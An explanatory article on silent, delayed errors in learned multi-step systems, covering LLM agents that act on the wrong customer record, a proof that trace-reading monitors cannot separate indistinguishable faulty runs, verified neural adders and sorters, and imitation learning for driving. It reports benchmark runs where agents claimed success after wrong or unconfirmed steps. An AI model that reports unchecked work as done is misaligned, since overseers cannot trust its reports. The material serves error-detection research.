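# Silent, Delayed Errors in Learned Multi-Step Systems

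## What makes a multi-step error silent

A learned executor is a trained system that carries out a procedure as a sequence of steps, each depending on the state left by earlier steps. Examples include a neural network that adds two long numbers digit by digit, a driving program that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers, and a language-model agent, which uses software by issuing commands (tool calls) and reading the results. Any of these can take a wrong step that produces no error message, continue, and show the damage much later. A silent failure is a wrong step after which everything the system and its monitors observe at the time looks the same as in a correct run. Delay is the number of steps, or the time, between a wrong step and its first visible effect on the result.

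Suppose a dental practice emails a supplier and asks to move to annual billing. The supplier's AI agent needs 40 steps to do this. At step 3 it searches for the customer, finds two unrelated practices in the same town called Northfield Dental, and picks the wrong one. The remaining 37 steps all succeed: the agent changes the billing plan, applies a credit, schedules the invoices and sends a confirmation to the address on the account. A month later the practice that wrote the email gets another monthly invoice and complains.

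*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary for such a run, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The state is everything that determines what happens next. Here, that is every record in the supplier's database and the identity of the practice that sent the email. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, such as a list of search results. An action is what the agent does in response. The policy is the rule that determines the next action from the observations and actions so far, and the trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run.

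Partial observability means that the system sees only part of the state. Office agents nearly always work under it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-management software, the agent sees the conversation, the instructions and the results of its own tool calls, but never the underlying database or the simulated customer's private instructions.

### Three conditions for silence

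Three conditions together keep the mistake at step 3 hidden, and each is necessary. The wrong action looks acceptable, its effect falls on a part of the state that nobody observes, and no check reads that part until later.

A command to open the wrong Northfield account would pass validation code because it is well formed and names a real, active account with the requested name. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents built on five models on 60 office tasks full of confusable people, documents and accounts. No run used the wrong tool, but the agents without special safeguards acted on the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. Scoring only the choice of tool would have missed these errors. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

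Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested something close to the Northfield case. In a retail customer-service benchmark, they gave each requesting customer a double with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When the double came first, 13 agents changed the double's records or used its payment method in 23% of 1,131 conversations. In 19%, they did so without questioning the account in any earlier message. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, wrote to the wrong account in about one conversation in five. The fault can also start in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers the case where a tool's reply is well formed and carries a success code but contains a wrong number.

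The unobserved part of the state is easiest to see where software makes changes automatically. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built an office environment with 55 automatic workflows that run out of the agent's sight. In one example, the agent assigns equipment to an employee, who then has more than three items. This triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance below the level required for equipment they already hold. The agent receives only success messages. When Gupta and colleagues added a log of every database change to the tool replies, the same models' task success rose by up to a factor of seven, so a good part of their failures came from missing information rather than bad reasoning.

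The last condition matters because someone could still find the error by checking. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of long tasks in real business software, includes a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company customer, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program. At step 259 of 398, it instead created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, with the company listed only as a detail on her record, and noted the step as a success. It then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her. At step 311, it opened a balance report, found the expected $55,000 beside "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)", and marked the accounting work as done. Only the benchmark's own script exposed the mistake, by searching the database for a customer called Arcturus Digital after the run.

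*SaaS-Bench* slightly overstates the case in describing this error as invisible during execution. A company entered correctly would presumably have appeared under its own name alone. The label therefore held a clue for anyone who knew the program's naming rule, but the agent was checking a sum, which was correct.

A system can have many checks and still have none that covers the part that failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a single personal-assistant system that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% were discovered because a person noticed something odd in the system's output. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, but for months 67 of those checks ran empty code and so always passed. Wu selected the incidents for being silent, so the 70% figure cannot be generalized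 to all failures.

### The limit on passive monitoring

A simple proof shows that even a more capable monitor could not have caught the error at step 3 by reading the same trace.

Take all the runs in which the search lists two Northfield accounts and the agent picks the one at the top. In the correct runs the top account belongs to the sender of the email. In the faulty runs it belongs to the other practice. Write *o* for the whole sequence of observations up to *d* steps after the pick, *P(o)* for the probability of that sequence in a correct run, and *Q(o)* for its probability in a faulty run. A monitor is any rule that reads *o* and raises an alarm with some probability *m(o)* between 0 and 1. Summing over all possible sequences gives:

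false-alarm rate = Σ *P(o)* *m(o)*

detection rate = Σ *Q(o)* *m(o)*

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ [*Q(o)* − *P(o)*] *m(o)*

If correct and faulty runs produce the same distribution of observations for those *d* steps, then *P(o)* = *Q(o)* for every sequence, every bracket is zero, and the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both kinds of run, whatever the choice of *m*. Letting the monitor read the agent's actions as well does not help, because the policy picks them from the history alone.

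On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty runs, such a monitor is right half the time. If one run in fifty is faulty, only one flagged run in fifty will be faulty, the same as if runs were flagged at random. A rule that flags every search with two matching accounts would flag all the wrong picks in the example, but also all the right ones. The rule is useful for deciding when to stop and ask the customer, but it can't distinguish wrong picks from right ones.

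In real cases, the two distributions are rarely identical. If the agent errs more often with common names, for example, they differ slightly, and a monitor can use the difference to detect errors. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observation sequences. If that distance is 0.1, the best possible accuracy on the balanced test set is 55%.

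Watching for longer does not always help either. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) studies random processes whose outputs are visible but whose states are hidden. If two processes produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, even a monitor that sees many runs "can only guess" which one it is watching. If the probabilities differ, many runs are enough to tell the processes apart, but a single run may not be, however long it gets. Kiefer and Sistla prove that a monitor watching a single run can reduce its chance of error below any chosen level only when the total variation distance between the two processes' distributions over infinite output sequences equals 1.

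An agent, unlike a monitor, chooses what to look at, and Zhao and colleagues show when this does not help it tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose there is one matching customer in a safe world and two in a dangerous world, and every lookup available to the agent returns results with the same probabilities in both. The agent's first move has the same distribution in both worlds because it has seen the same things. The result of that move therefore has the same distribution too, as does every later move and result. The agent is thus equally likely to go ahead without asking in either world. Adding a check that reads only the trace, such as a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews each command, lowers the rate of acting by the same amount in both worlds.

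Their experiments support this. A prompt line telling agents to ask when several records fit made most of them much less willing to act, even when only one record existed. When the search returned only the first match, the rate at which each agent acted with that line differed by no more than 9 percentage points between one record and two, so the line made agents more reluctant in general without helping them tell the two cases apart. Stronger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra went ahead with the irreversible action in 93 to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and no sign of another. When it also returned a count of two, they opened the second record every time and never went ahead with the action.

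A check must therefore obtain new observations. In the retail test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lookup with one that requires the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Wrong-account changes fell to zero, which follows from the design as long as the customer knows the street and tells the truth. The completion rate is more informative. The agent completed the task in 66.5% of conversations, compared with 66.0% when the database had no double, so the check did not lower the completion rate there. The new observation must also distinguish between the possible customers. The two newer models made 14 changes after questioning the account; ten followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

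### Silence and delay

An error is silent if no one can observe the step going wrong when it happens, and delayed if its consequences take time to show. The two often occur together, as in the Northfield case, but either can occur alone.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives a toy example of a silent error with hardly any delay. An observer watches a stream of symbols that is normally *p* at every step. When a hidden error occurs, the observer sees *p* at that step and the next, then *r* from there on. The error is therefore invisible when it happens but certain two steps later. If the stream instead stayed at *p* forever after an error, the observer would never find out. If it switched to *r* after a finite but unbounded number of steps, the observer would always find out eventually, but no fixed deadline of *D* steps would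 be long enough for every run.

*SaaS-Bench* describes a run in which the error was delayed but not silent. The agent had to enter a bill dated 20 March. At step 124 it reopened the bill and correctly noted that the date was 19 March. It clicked the edit button, moved on to the payment without confirming that the correction had taken effect, and at step 210 declared the bill "dated 2026-03-20". The final check failed. The evidence was in the trace for 86 steps, so a monitor that only followed up on the agent's notes could have caught this error, though it would not have helped with Northfield Dental.

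### What a training signal can reveal

The same problem arises in training, where a signal has to correct the step that caused the error. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that in most decision problems, feedback comes late and gives little indication of which action was responsible. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each earlier step contributed to a later outcome, and its difficulty depends a good deal on which of four signals the training uses.

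Input-output pairs contain an input and the correct final output, such as an email and the database as it should look after the email is processed. They can show that a run's final output is wrong, but not which step caused the error. They also cannot reveal a wrong step if the final output is still correct.

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy from expert traces, which are recordings of someone doing the job well. Comparing the system with a trace can show that its choice at step 3 differs from the expert's, but the trace doesn't show how to recover from a mistake the expert never made. This contributes to compounding error, in which one mistake makes later ones more likely or more harmful. Partial observability is another problem, because the expert may use information that the trace doesn't record. If the clerk who made the recording picked the right Northfield account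 because she recognised the sender, her trace contains the choice but not the reason.

An outcome reward, a single score at the end of a run, can show that the run failed if the scorer checks the part of the state that went wrong, but it can't show which of the 40 steps caused the failure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* scores agents this way, with no reward along the way and success only if every check on the trace and the final database passes. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which trains customer-service agents, also uses an outcome reward. Its benchmark provides intermediate scores, but the method uses them only for diagnosis and for screening examples, not as extra reward. The timing of the score also matters. A scorer that looked only at the success messages at step 40 would give the Northfield run full marks, and training would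 then make the same wrong pick more likely.

A step reward, also called a process reward, is a score for an individual step. It can identify step 3 as the error only if whoever assigns it has evidence that the account is the wrong one. A step reward computed from the trace alone is a monitor in the sense of the proof above, so the same limit applies. Even a scorer with full access to the database has to decide how much each step is worth. In the Arcturus Digital run, the check on the customer record was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake it tested for.

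## Learned addition and sorting, tested and proved

Adding two long numbers is one of the simplest long procedures. Ordinary code can compute the right answer to any sum for a tester to compare against, and no part of the problem depends on a customer or database that the tester can't see. A learned executor can still fail silently on it. If a network drops a carry halfway through, the result still looks like an ordinary number, and a tester will find the error only by trying a sum with that kind of carry.

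### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network to add and multiply binary numbers from input-output pairs alone. The Neural GPU, named after the graphics processors that run many small calculations in parallel, works on a grid of cells. For two 20-bit numbers the grid is 41 positions long, one for each bit and one for the plus sign, and four cells wide, with 24 real numbers in each cell. At the start, the cells along one edge hold codes for the input symbols and everything else is zero. The network then updates all the cells at once:

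new *s* = *u* · *s* + (1 − *u*) · tanh(*U* ∗ (*r* · *s*) + *B*)

Here *s* is the content of the grid and *B* is a learned constant. The star is convolution, in which each cell takes a weighted sum over itself and its immediate neighbours, using the same learned weights *U* everywhere. The network computes the gates *u* and *r*, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the same neighbourhoods. The gate *u* sets how much of its old content a cell keeps, and *r* sets how much of the old content enters the sum. Each step applies two such updates, and the network takes as many steps as there are input symbols. It then reads one output symbol from each cell along the edge.

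Since the weights don't depend on length, the same network runs on numbers of any size. But content moves only a few cells per step, so a carry that crosses many columns has to stay correct through many updates.

Training compares only the output symbols with the right answer, so the network has to learn carrying without being shown how. Kaiser and Sutskever used 10,000 random examples for each length up to 20 bits, moving on to longer numbers once the network did well on shorter ones. They then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. A recurrent network with attention, trained the same way for comparison, got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none of the 100-bit sums. However, they trained 729 networks for each task, with different settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights), and reported that usually only a few worked without error at 2,000 bits.

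### Long carries

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) looked for inputs that would make the same architecture fail. Their adders got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond training, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. The adders did worse on sums with long carries. In the binary sum 01111111 + 00000001, for example, the rightmost column produces a carry that passes through six more columns before reaching the leftmost one. The binary adders typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns, and most decimal adders stopped working reliably after six.

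Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different seeds to find out how much depended on luck, and recorded the carry length at which each one got half the sums wrong. For 94% of the adders, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Almost all the others, 5.5% of the total, reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. They estimate, very roughly, that finding an adder this way that works up to 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

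Adding long carries to the training data only made the errors start at longer carries. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20 columns. The trained network then usually got carries of length 20 right and carries of length 30 wrong. We should expect this from training on input-output pairs. "Pass the carry on for as long as necessary" and "pass the carry on for up to 20 columns" give the same answer to every sum in the training set, so both rules have the same training loss.

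One multiplication network made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers and multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but failed on many single-digit products when the digits had many leading zeros. For 2 × 1 with 99 zeros before each digit, the output was a huge number with a block of sixes in the middle. One randomly trained model got 38 of the 100 possible single-digit pairs wrong in this form. Networks from different seeds failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging several networks can remove those errors, but not the carry errors, because all the networks consistently failed on long carries.

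### How many random tests it would take

Price and colleagues give the probability of a *k*-step carry in random binary numbers as 2^−*k*. (For decimal numbers they print 10^*k*, which can't be a probability; they mean 10^−*k*.)

A binary carry starts in a column where both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4. A column passes it on if exactly one of its bits is 1, which has probability 1/2. A carry that travels 30 columns therefore needs one column to start it and 29 to pass it on:

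1/4 × (1/2)^29 = 2^−31

A 100-bit sum has 71 columns in which such a carry could start, so the expected number per sum is 71 × 2^−31, or about one in 30 million. The quicker estimate, 100 × 2^−30, gives about one in ten million. Either way, a tester needs to run tens of millions of random sums to expect one 30-bit carry.

The same calculation explains the high headline scores. About one in 52,000 random 100-bit sums has a carry of more than 20 columns, so a network that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score 99.998%. Long decimal carries are rarer, because a column passes a carry on only if its two digits add up to exactly nine. A carry of nine digits or more, long enough to make most of the 1,121 adders fail, occurs in about one in 2.4 million random 100-digit sums.

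What does a clean test establish, then? Suppose a network has a true error rate of *p* on the kind of input the tester draws. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For ten thousand correct sums, that limit is about 0.03%.

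That bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Numbers in real use are seldom uniformly random. Prices and limits cluster just below round figures, and someone will eventually add 1 to 99,999,999. A tester would need about 90 million random 100-bit sums to rule out, with the same confidence, that a network always fails on 30-bit carries, but a single sum chosen to produce such a carry would expose the fault.

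The rule also assumes that nobody picked the network by its score on those same tests. If someone tries 729 networks and keeps one that passed, a bad network has had up to 729 chances to pass by luck, and the safe bound rises to ln(729/0.05)/*n*, or about 9.6/*n*. The original rule applies again if the chosen network is then tested on new cases.

Later work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, has used purpose-built tests. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) includes a test set with at least 500 sums for each maximum carry length. Transformers that wrote the answer starting from the last digit stayed nearly perfect at every length. Those that wrote it in the usual order fell to 80% accuracy when carries crossed all 20 digits. This makes sense, since the first digit of such an answer depends on a carry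 that starts at the last digit.

Purpose-built tests can also miss errors, because they cover only the difficulties someone thought of. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts addition problems by carry structure. Three versions of a language model correctly answered 96.8 to 100% of the sums with a carry through every digit, but only 65.6 to 73.8% of the sums whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain. A tester who had read Price and colleagues and added only long-carry problems would have concluded that these models make almost no errors.

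### Learning from every step

A network trained only on input-output pairs has to find its own procedure. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) introduced a network, the NPI, that instead learns the procedure from execution traces, which record every step a correct program takes.

For addition, the NPI works on a scratch pad with four rows: the two input numbers, the carries and the output. Each row has a pointer, and the network receives only the four values under the pointers. It has a small library of programs. ADD handles the whole sum, ADD1 adds a single column, CARRY writes a 1 in the next column of the carry row, LSHIFT moves the pointers left, and ACT makes the actual changes to the pad. At the core is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a hidden state, which is a list of real numbers that the network updates at every step and that carries information forward.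 Whenever a program starts, the hidden state is set to zero, and then the following loop runs:

1. An encoder turns the four visible values and the program's arguments into a vector.
2. The LSTM combines this vector with a code for the current program and with the hidden state, and produces a new hidden state.
3. From the new hidden state, the network computes the probability that the program is finished, the next program to call, and the arguments for that program.
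4. If the current program is ACT, a pointer moves or a value appears on the pad. Otherwise the chosen program starts, with its own hidden state at zero, while the caller's hidden state waits on a stack.
5. If the probability of being finished is above 0.5, control returns to the caller. If not, the loop repeats.

To compute 96 + 125, ADD calls ADD1, which writes a 1 in the output row (6 + 5 = 11) and calls CARRY. ADD then calls LSHIFT to move to the next column, calls ADD1 again, and so on.

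Training maximizes the probability of the recorded next program, arguments and stopping decision at every step. This is behaviour cloning with a computer program as the expert. If the network fails to write a carry, the training loss rises at that step, so there is no credit assignment problem. Learning also takes far less data than it did for the Neural GPU, which had about 200,000 examples. Reed and de Freitas trained an adder on 32 examples of up to 20 digits, and it made no errors at any length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

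The NPI did less well at sorting. It learned bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its pointers moved the wrong number of steps in a sweep. Each move was legal, so the mistake would look like normal operation until someone inspected the finished list. Although every step was supervised during training, the network had evidently not learned to repeat a step as many times as necessary.

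### How recursion makes a proof possible

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) attributed the failures to the hidden state. In the original traces, a single call of ADD loops over all the columns. By column 50, the hidden state has been updated over 49 earlier columns, and nobody can tell from its list of real numbers whether it still leads to the right action. The hidden state is an unobserved part of the state, like the database in an office agent's task, except that it sits inside the learned system.

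They fixed this by changing the traces and leaving the network's loop as it was. In the new traces, ADD handles one column, shifts the pointers, and then calls itself. The original NPI already set the hidden state to zero at the start of every call, so this one extra line resets it after each column. The next column needs only the carry from the previous ones, and the carry is on the pad.

This allows a proof by induction. Suppose that ADD starts at a column with digits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c*. A correct call has to do one of two things:

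- Base case: if no digits are left, it finishes.
- Reduction rule: otherwise it writes the last digit of *a* + *b* + *c* in the output row, writes a carry in the next column if the total is 10 or more, moves the pointers left and calls ADD.

If tests have shown that the network does the right thing in every such situation, then a call with no columns left is correct. If calls with *n* columns left are correct, so is a call with *n* + 1 columns left, because it deals with one column correctly and passes the rest to a call with *n* columns, which starts from the same zeroed hidden state as any other. So the network adds numbers of every length correctly. A carry across 30 columns takes 30 calls, each with a 1 in the carry row, so the last column is no harder than the first.

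Cai and colleagues test whether the network *M* gives the same next step as the correct program *P* for every input sequence *i* in a set *V*. *V* contains every input sequence that can occur within a single call on any valid problem. Without recursion, *V* is infinite because longer sums produce longer sequences. With recursion, each call of ADD has a fixed length and touches only two adjacent columns, so *V* is finite.

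They covered *V* for addition with 20,181 test sums. Four digits and an incoming carry have 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 20,000 possible combinations, which presumably account for nearly all of these sums. The network was trained on only 200 traces, with numbers of at most three digits, and passed every test.

With the full training set, the adders with and without recursion both got every sum right, up to 5,000 digits, so ordinary testing would not have shown the value of recursion. When Cai and colleagues cut the training data to five one-digit sums, only the recursive adder could do longer sums made up of those five, such as 822 + 233.

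Topological sort puts the points of a network of one-way links into an order that respects every link. Its results were similar to those for addition. With the full training set, both versions solved every graph that Cai and colleagues tried, up to 120 points, and they differed only when trained on a single trace from a five-point graph. For bubble sort and for quicksort, which repeatedly splits a list into smaller and larger items, the versions differed even with the full training set. The table gives the share of random problems each network solved.

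| Task and training data | Problem size | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, lists of up to 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 4 | 10% | 100% |
| | 8 to 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, lists of 5 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| | 30 | 3.3% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort, one graph of 5 points | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
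| | 8 to 70 | 0% | 100% |

Bubble sort also shows that partial recursion may not be enough. Its traces contain three loops. When Cai and colleagues made only the outermost loop recursive, accuracy was 23% on lists of three and 10% on lists of four.

Each percentage for the sorting tasks comes from 30 random problems. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 successes out of 30 only put the error rate below about 10%, so the column of perfect scores is weak evidence by itself. The proof provides the main evidence, and for sorting it needs few tests: 73 graphs for topological sort, one list of ten numbers for quicksort and one list of ten for bubble sort. A single list can be enough because sorting it takes many calls, which together cover every situation in *V*.

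### What the proof depends on

This method requires an existing correct program. Cai and colleagues used one both to generate the training traces and as the standard for the proof. If that program had a bug, the network could learn it and still pass every test. A learned adder of this kind is therefore of little practical use, but it shows that ordinary training can produce a network that is provably correct.

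The network must also base each decision on a small, fully visible set of facts. In the first version of bubble sort, the network received the two numbers to be compared, which made *V* too large to handle comfortably. For the version they verified, Cai and colleagues gave it the result of the comparison instead. They also had to rewrite quicksort because the earlier version's extra operations made *V* hard to work out, even though that version had performed just as well in tests. They expect the method to fail for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, where the number of possible observations may be infinite.

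People must also establish that *V* is complete by reasoning about the program. For addition, they assumed that the two numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. They say that both assumptions are easy to drop if more tests are added. But the Neural GPU's multiplication failed on zero-padded numbers, so a proof that excludes them would leave out an important case.

Such a proof also assumes that the arithmetic gives the same results on every machine. Computers round when they add real numbers, so a network's output can change slightly with the order in which a chip does the additions. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that a language model writes from a specification, gives a condition that rules this out. Roughly, if all the numbers in a layer are multiples of a fixed unit and their absolute values never add up to more than 2^24 units, 32-bit arithmetic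 doesn't round at all, and testing every input in a finite set is a proof on any machine. An LSTM doesn't meet this condition, because its internal functions produce values that need rounding. So, strictly, a check of the NPI covers only the network as it ran on the machine that did the checking, though a difference in rounding could matter only where two possible next steps were almost tied.

### Guarantees for attention

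The NPI is an LSTM, but current language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. An attention layer scores every item in its input and takes an average in which higher-scoring items count more. That average is a real number that depends on the whole input, so the number of possible situations grows without limit as the input gets longer.

Some theoretical work seeks conditions under which success on short inputs guarantees success on long ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies how long the training inputs must be, given the complexity of the true rule and unlimited computing power. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if a transformer in a certain formal class matches the target on all inputs up to a certain length, it also matches the target on longer inputs. Checking all inputs is difficult in practice.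 *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes its framework as a best case, because it assumes that every example up to the given length is available and that training on them is perfect. There are about a trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, and the random samples that Price and colleagues used missed the rare ones. These theorems help explain when learning from short examples can work, but they don't certify a particular trained network.

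Another approach restricts attention so that the number of possible situations is finite again. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built an attention-based network for graph problems in which every node and edge is always in one of a few fixed states. Each node attends to exactly one neighbour instead of averaging over all of them. Numbers such as distances stay in a separate channel and are used only to break ties between neighbours. A node's next state therefore depends on a finite number of combinations, and they could test them all, much as Cai and colleagues had done for addition. After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network solved every test graph of up to 1,600 nodes, and the check of its transitions guarantees correct answers on graphs of any size.

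One of the comparison networks shows how a small error rate per step can hide a total failure. The task was breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node and records the neighbour from which it first reached each node. On graphs of 1,600 nodes, this network predicted the right neighbour for 98.5% of nodes but got no graph entirely right.

This network also learned from the steps of a correct algorithm. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it using only final answers on breadth-first search, one of its easiest tasks, no run reached a perfect score even in validation. The best runs learned a shortcut similar to a carry that works for 20 columns. They used their states to number the distances from the starting node, so they went wrong once the distances exceeded the number of states.

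*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a way around this, using an attention layer that learns from final answers and still allows a proof. The layer runs in a loop and keeps a record for every pair of items in its input. To decide something about a pair, it checks every third item, such as a person who might link two others in a family tree. It counts the third items that pass learned tests, compares the counts, and carries only the yes-or-no results into the next round. It rebuilds everything else from the original input between rounds, so no real-valued state can drift.

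Mohsenvand measured such drift in an ordinary looped network doing depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. The margin between the right answer and the nearest wrong one was comfortable at the depths in the training data, but it shrank with every further level until the network chose wrongly. This is a clear example of a delayed error, because the state is slightly off at each round but the output stays correct until the margin runs out.

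In the main test of the proofs, a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the new layer answered whether one person was an ancestor of another. The layer was trained on at most 16 statements at a time. With 1,000 statements, it answered every question correctly for each of six random seeds, while the language model alone scored 44%. Because the layer passes on only yes-or-no values, its behaviour can be written as a finite table. Two finite checks proved that all 23 trained layers that had learned the task were correct for any number of statements. For nine of them, Mohsenvand also had the proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

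So some attention layers now have guarantees of the kind that Cai and colleagues obtained, without needing traces of a correct program. These guarantees require a task with an exact definition and a special architecture, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of items. The proof also assumes that the family tree has no loops and that the language model reads each sentence correctly. If the model misreads a name, the layer's inferences will be valid but based on the wrong family tree.

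## Driving learned by copying an expert

A network could learn addition by copying because a short program supplied the traces, and recursion let Cai and colleagues list every situation the network would encounter. Nobody can list every situation that arises in driving. The traces come from a person who drives well, so they contain few of the situations that a less accurate copy will get into through its own errors.

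### The missing recoveries

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and coarse readings from a laser range finder, and selected one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions, each paired with the steering that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau also considered training it on a human driver instead, and warned that it would then need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as examples of accurate driving.

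Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau switched to a human driver. He used behaviour cloning, training the network to predict the person's current steering direction from the latest camera image. About five minutes of driving was enough to train it on a new road. But the person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back there. If the network let the van drift a metre to the right, the camera would show a view unlike any in the training data, and the network would have had no training in how to steer from there.

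Pomerleau solved this with geometry. His software shifted and rotated each camera image in 14 ways, by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be off course. It paired each altered image with the driver's recorded steering, adjusted to return the van to the point the driver had been heading for. Trained this way, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Few other tasks have a formula that produces both the faulty situation and the right response to it.

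In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller without such a remedy to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. The track floats in space, so bad steering can end in a fall. Each lap gave about 1,000 training examples, but training on more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike.

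They saw the same thing in Super Mario Bros., where the cloned controller often left Mario pressed against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do when Mario was right next to one.

### An error rate measured in the wrong place

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy with the lowest average error ε over the states that the expert visited. Once the policy drives, its own actions determine which states come next. Two policies that agree wherever the expert went have the same ε, even if, in other states, one steers back to the road and the other steers into the ditch. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this difference, since they come from the same expert.

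The camera shows when the car drifts off course, so drifting is not strictly a silent failure. But a developer who judges the network by held-out recordings will not see the fault.

A road that the learner can never regain shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at every step on the road the learner steers wrongly with probability ε, and that any wrong step puts the car in a ditch for good. The first mistake falls at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and it costs that step and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Summing over all *T* steps, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, do to explain compounding error, gives:

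expected steps lost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1) (*T* − *t* + 1) = *T* − [(1 − ε)/ε] × [1 − (1 − ε)^*T*]

With an error rate of 0.0001 per step and a road of 1,000 steps, the learner makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's recordings. When it drives the road itself, it loses an average of 48.4 steps per run. About 90% of these runs are perfect, and in the rest it loses about half the road on average.

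When ε*T* is small, the sum is close to ε*T*²/2, so doubling the road to 2,000 steps raises the loss almost fourfold, to 187 steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a general bound: if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, a cloned policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε, which is 100 steps for the 1,000-step road. On some tasks the penalty does grow with the square of the length, so no proof can remove the square without further assumptions.

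### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' answer was to collect training data in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task. In the early rounds the expert may take over some of the steps at random.
3. The expert labels every state visited in step 2 with the action the expert would have taken there.
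4. These labelled states join all the data from earlier rounds.
5. A new policy learns from the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

In the racing game, with one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger taught the controller to get unstuck, because Mario got stuck during training and the planner labelled those moments too. Mario travelled an average of about 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Letting the planner take some of the early steps raised the average to 3,030, probably because it freed Mario from obstacles and produced more varied data.

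The guarantee for DAgger depends on a quantity *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the learner drives for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step. This happens with average probability ε, now measured on the learner's own states, and costs at most *u*. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes *T* such moves, so:

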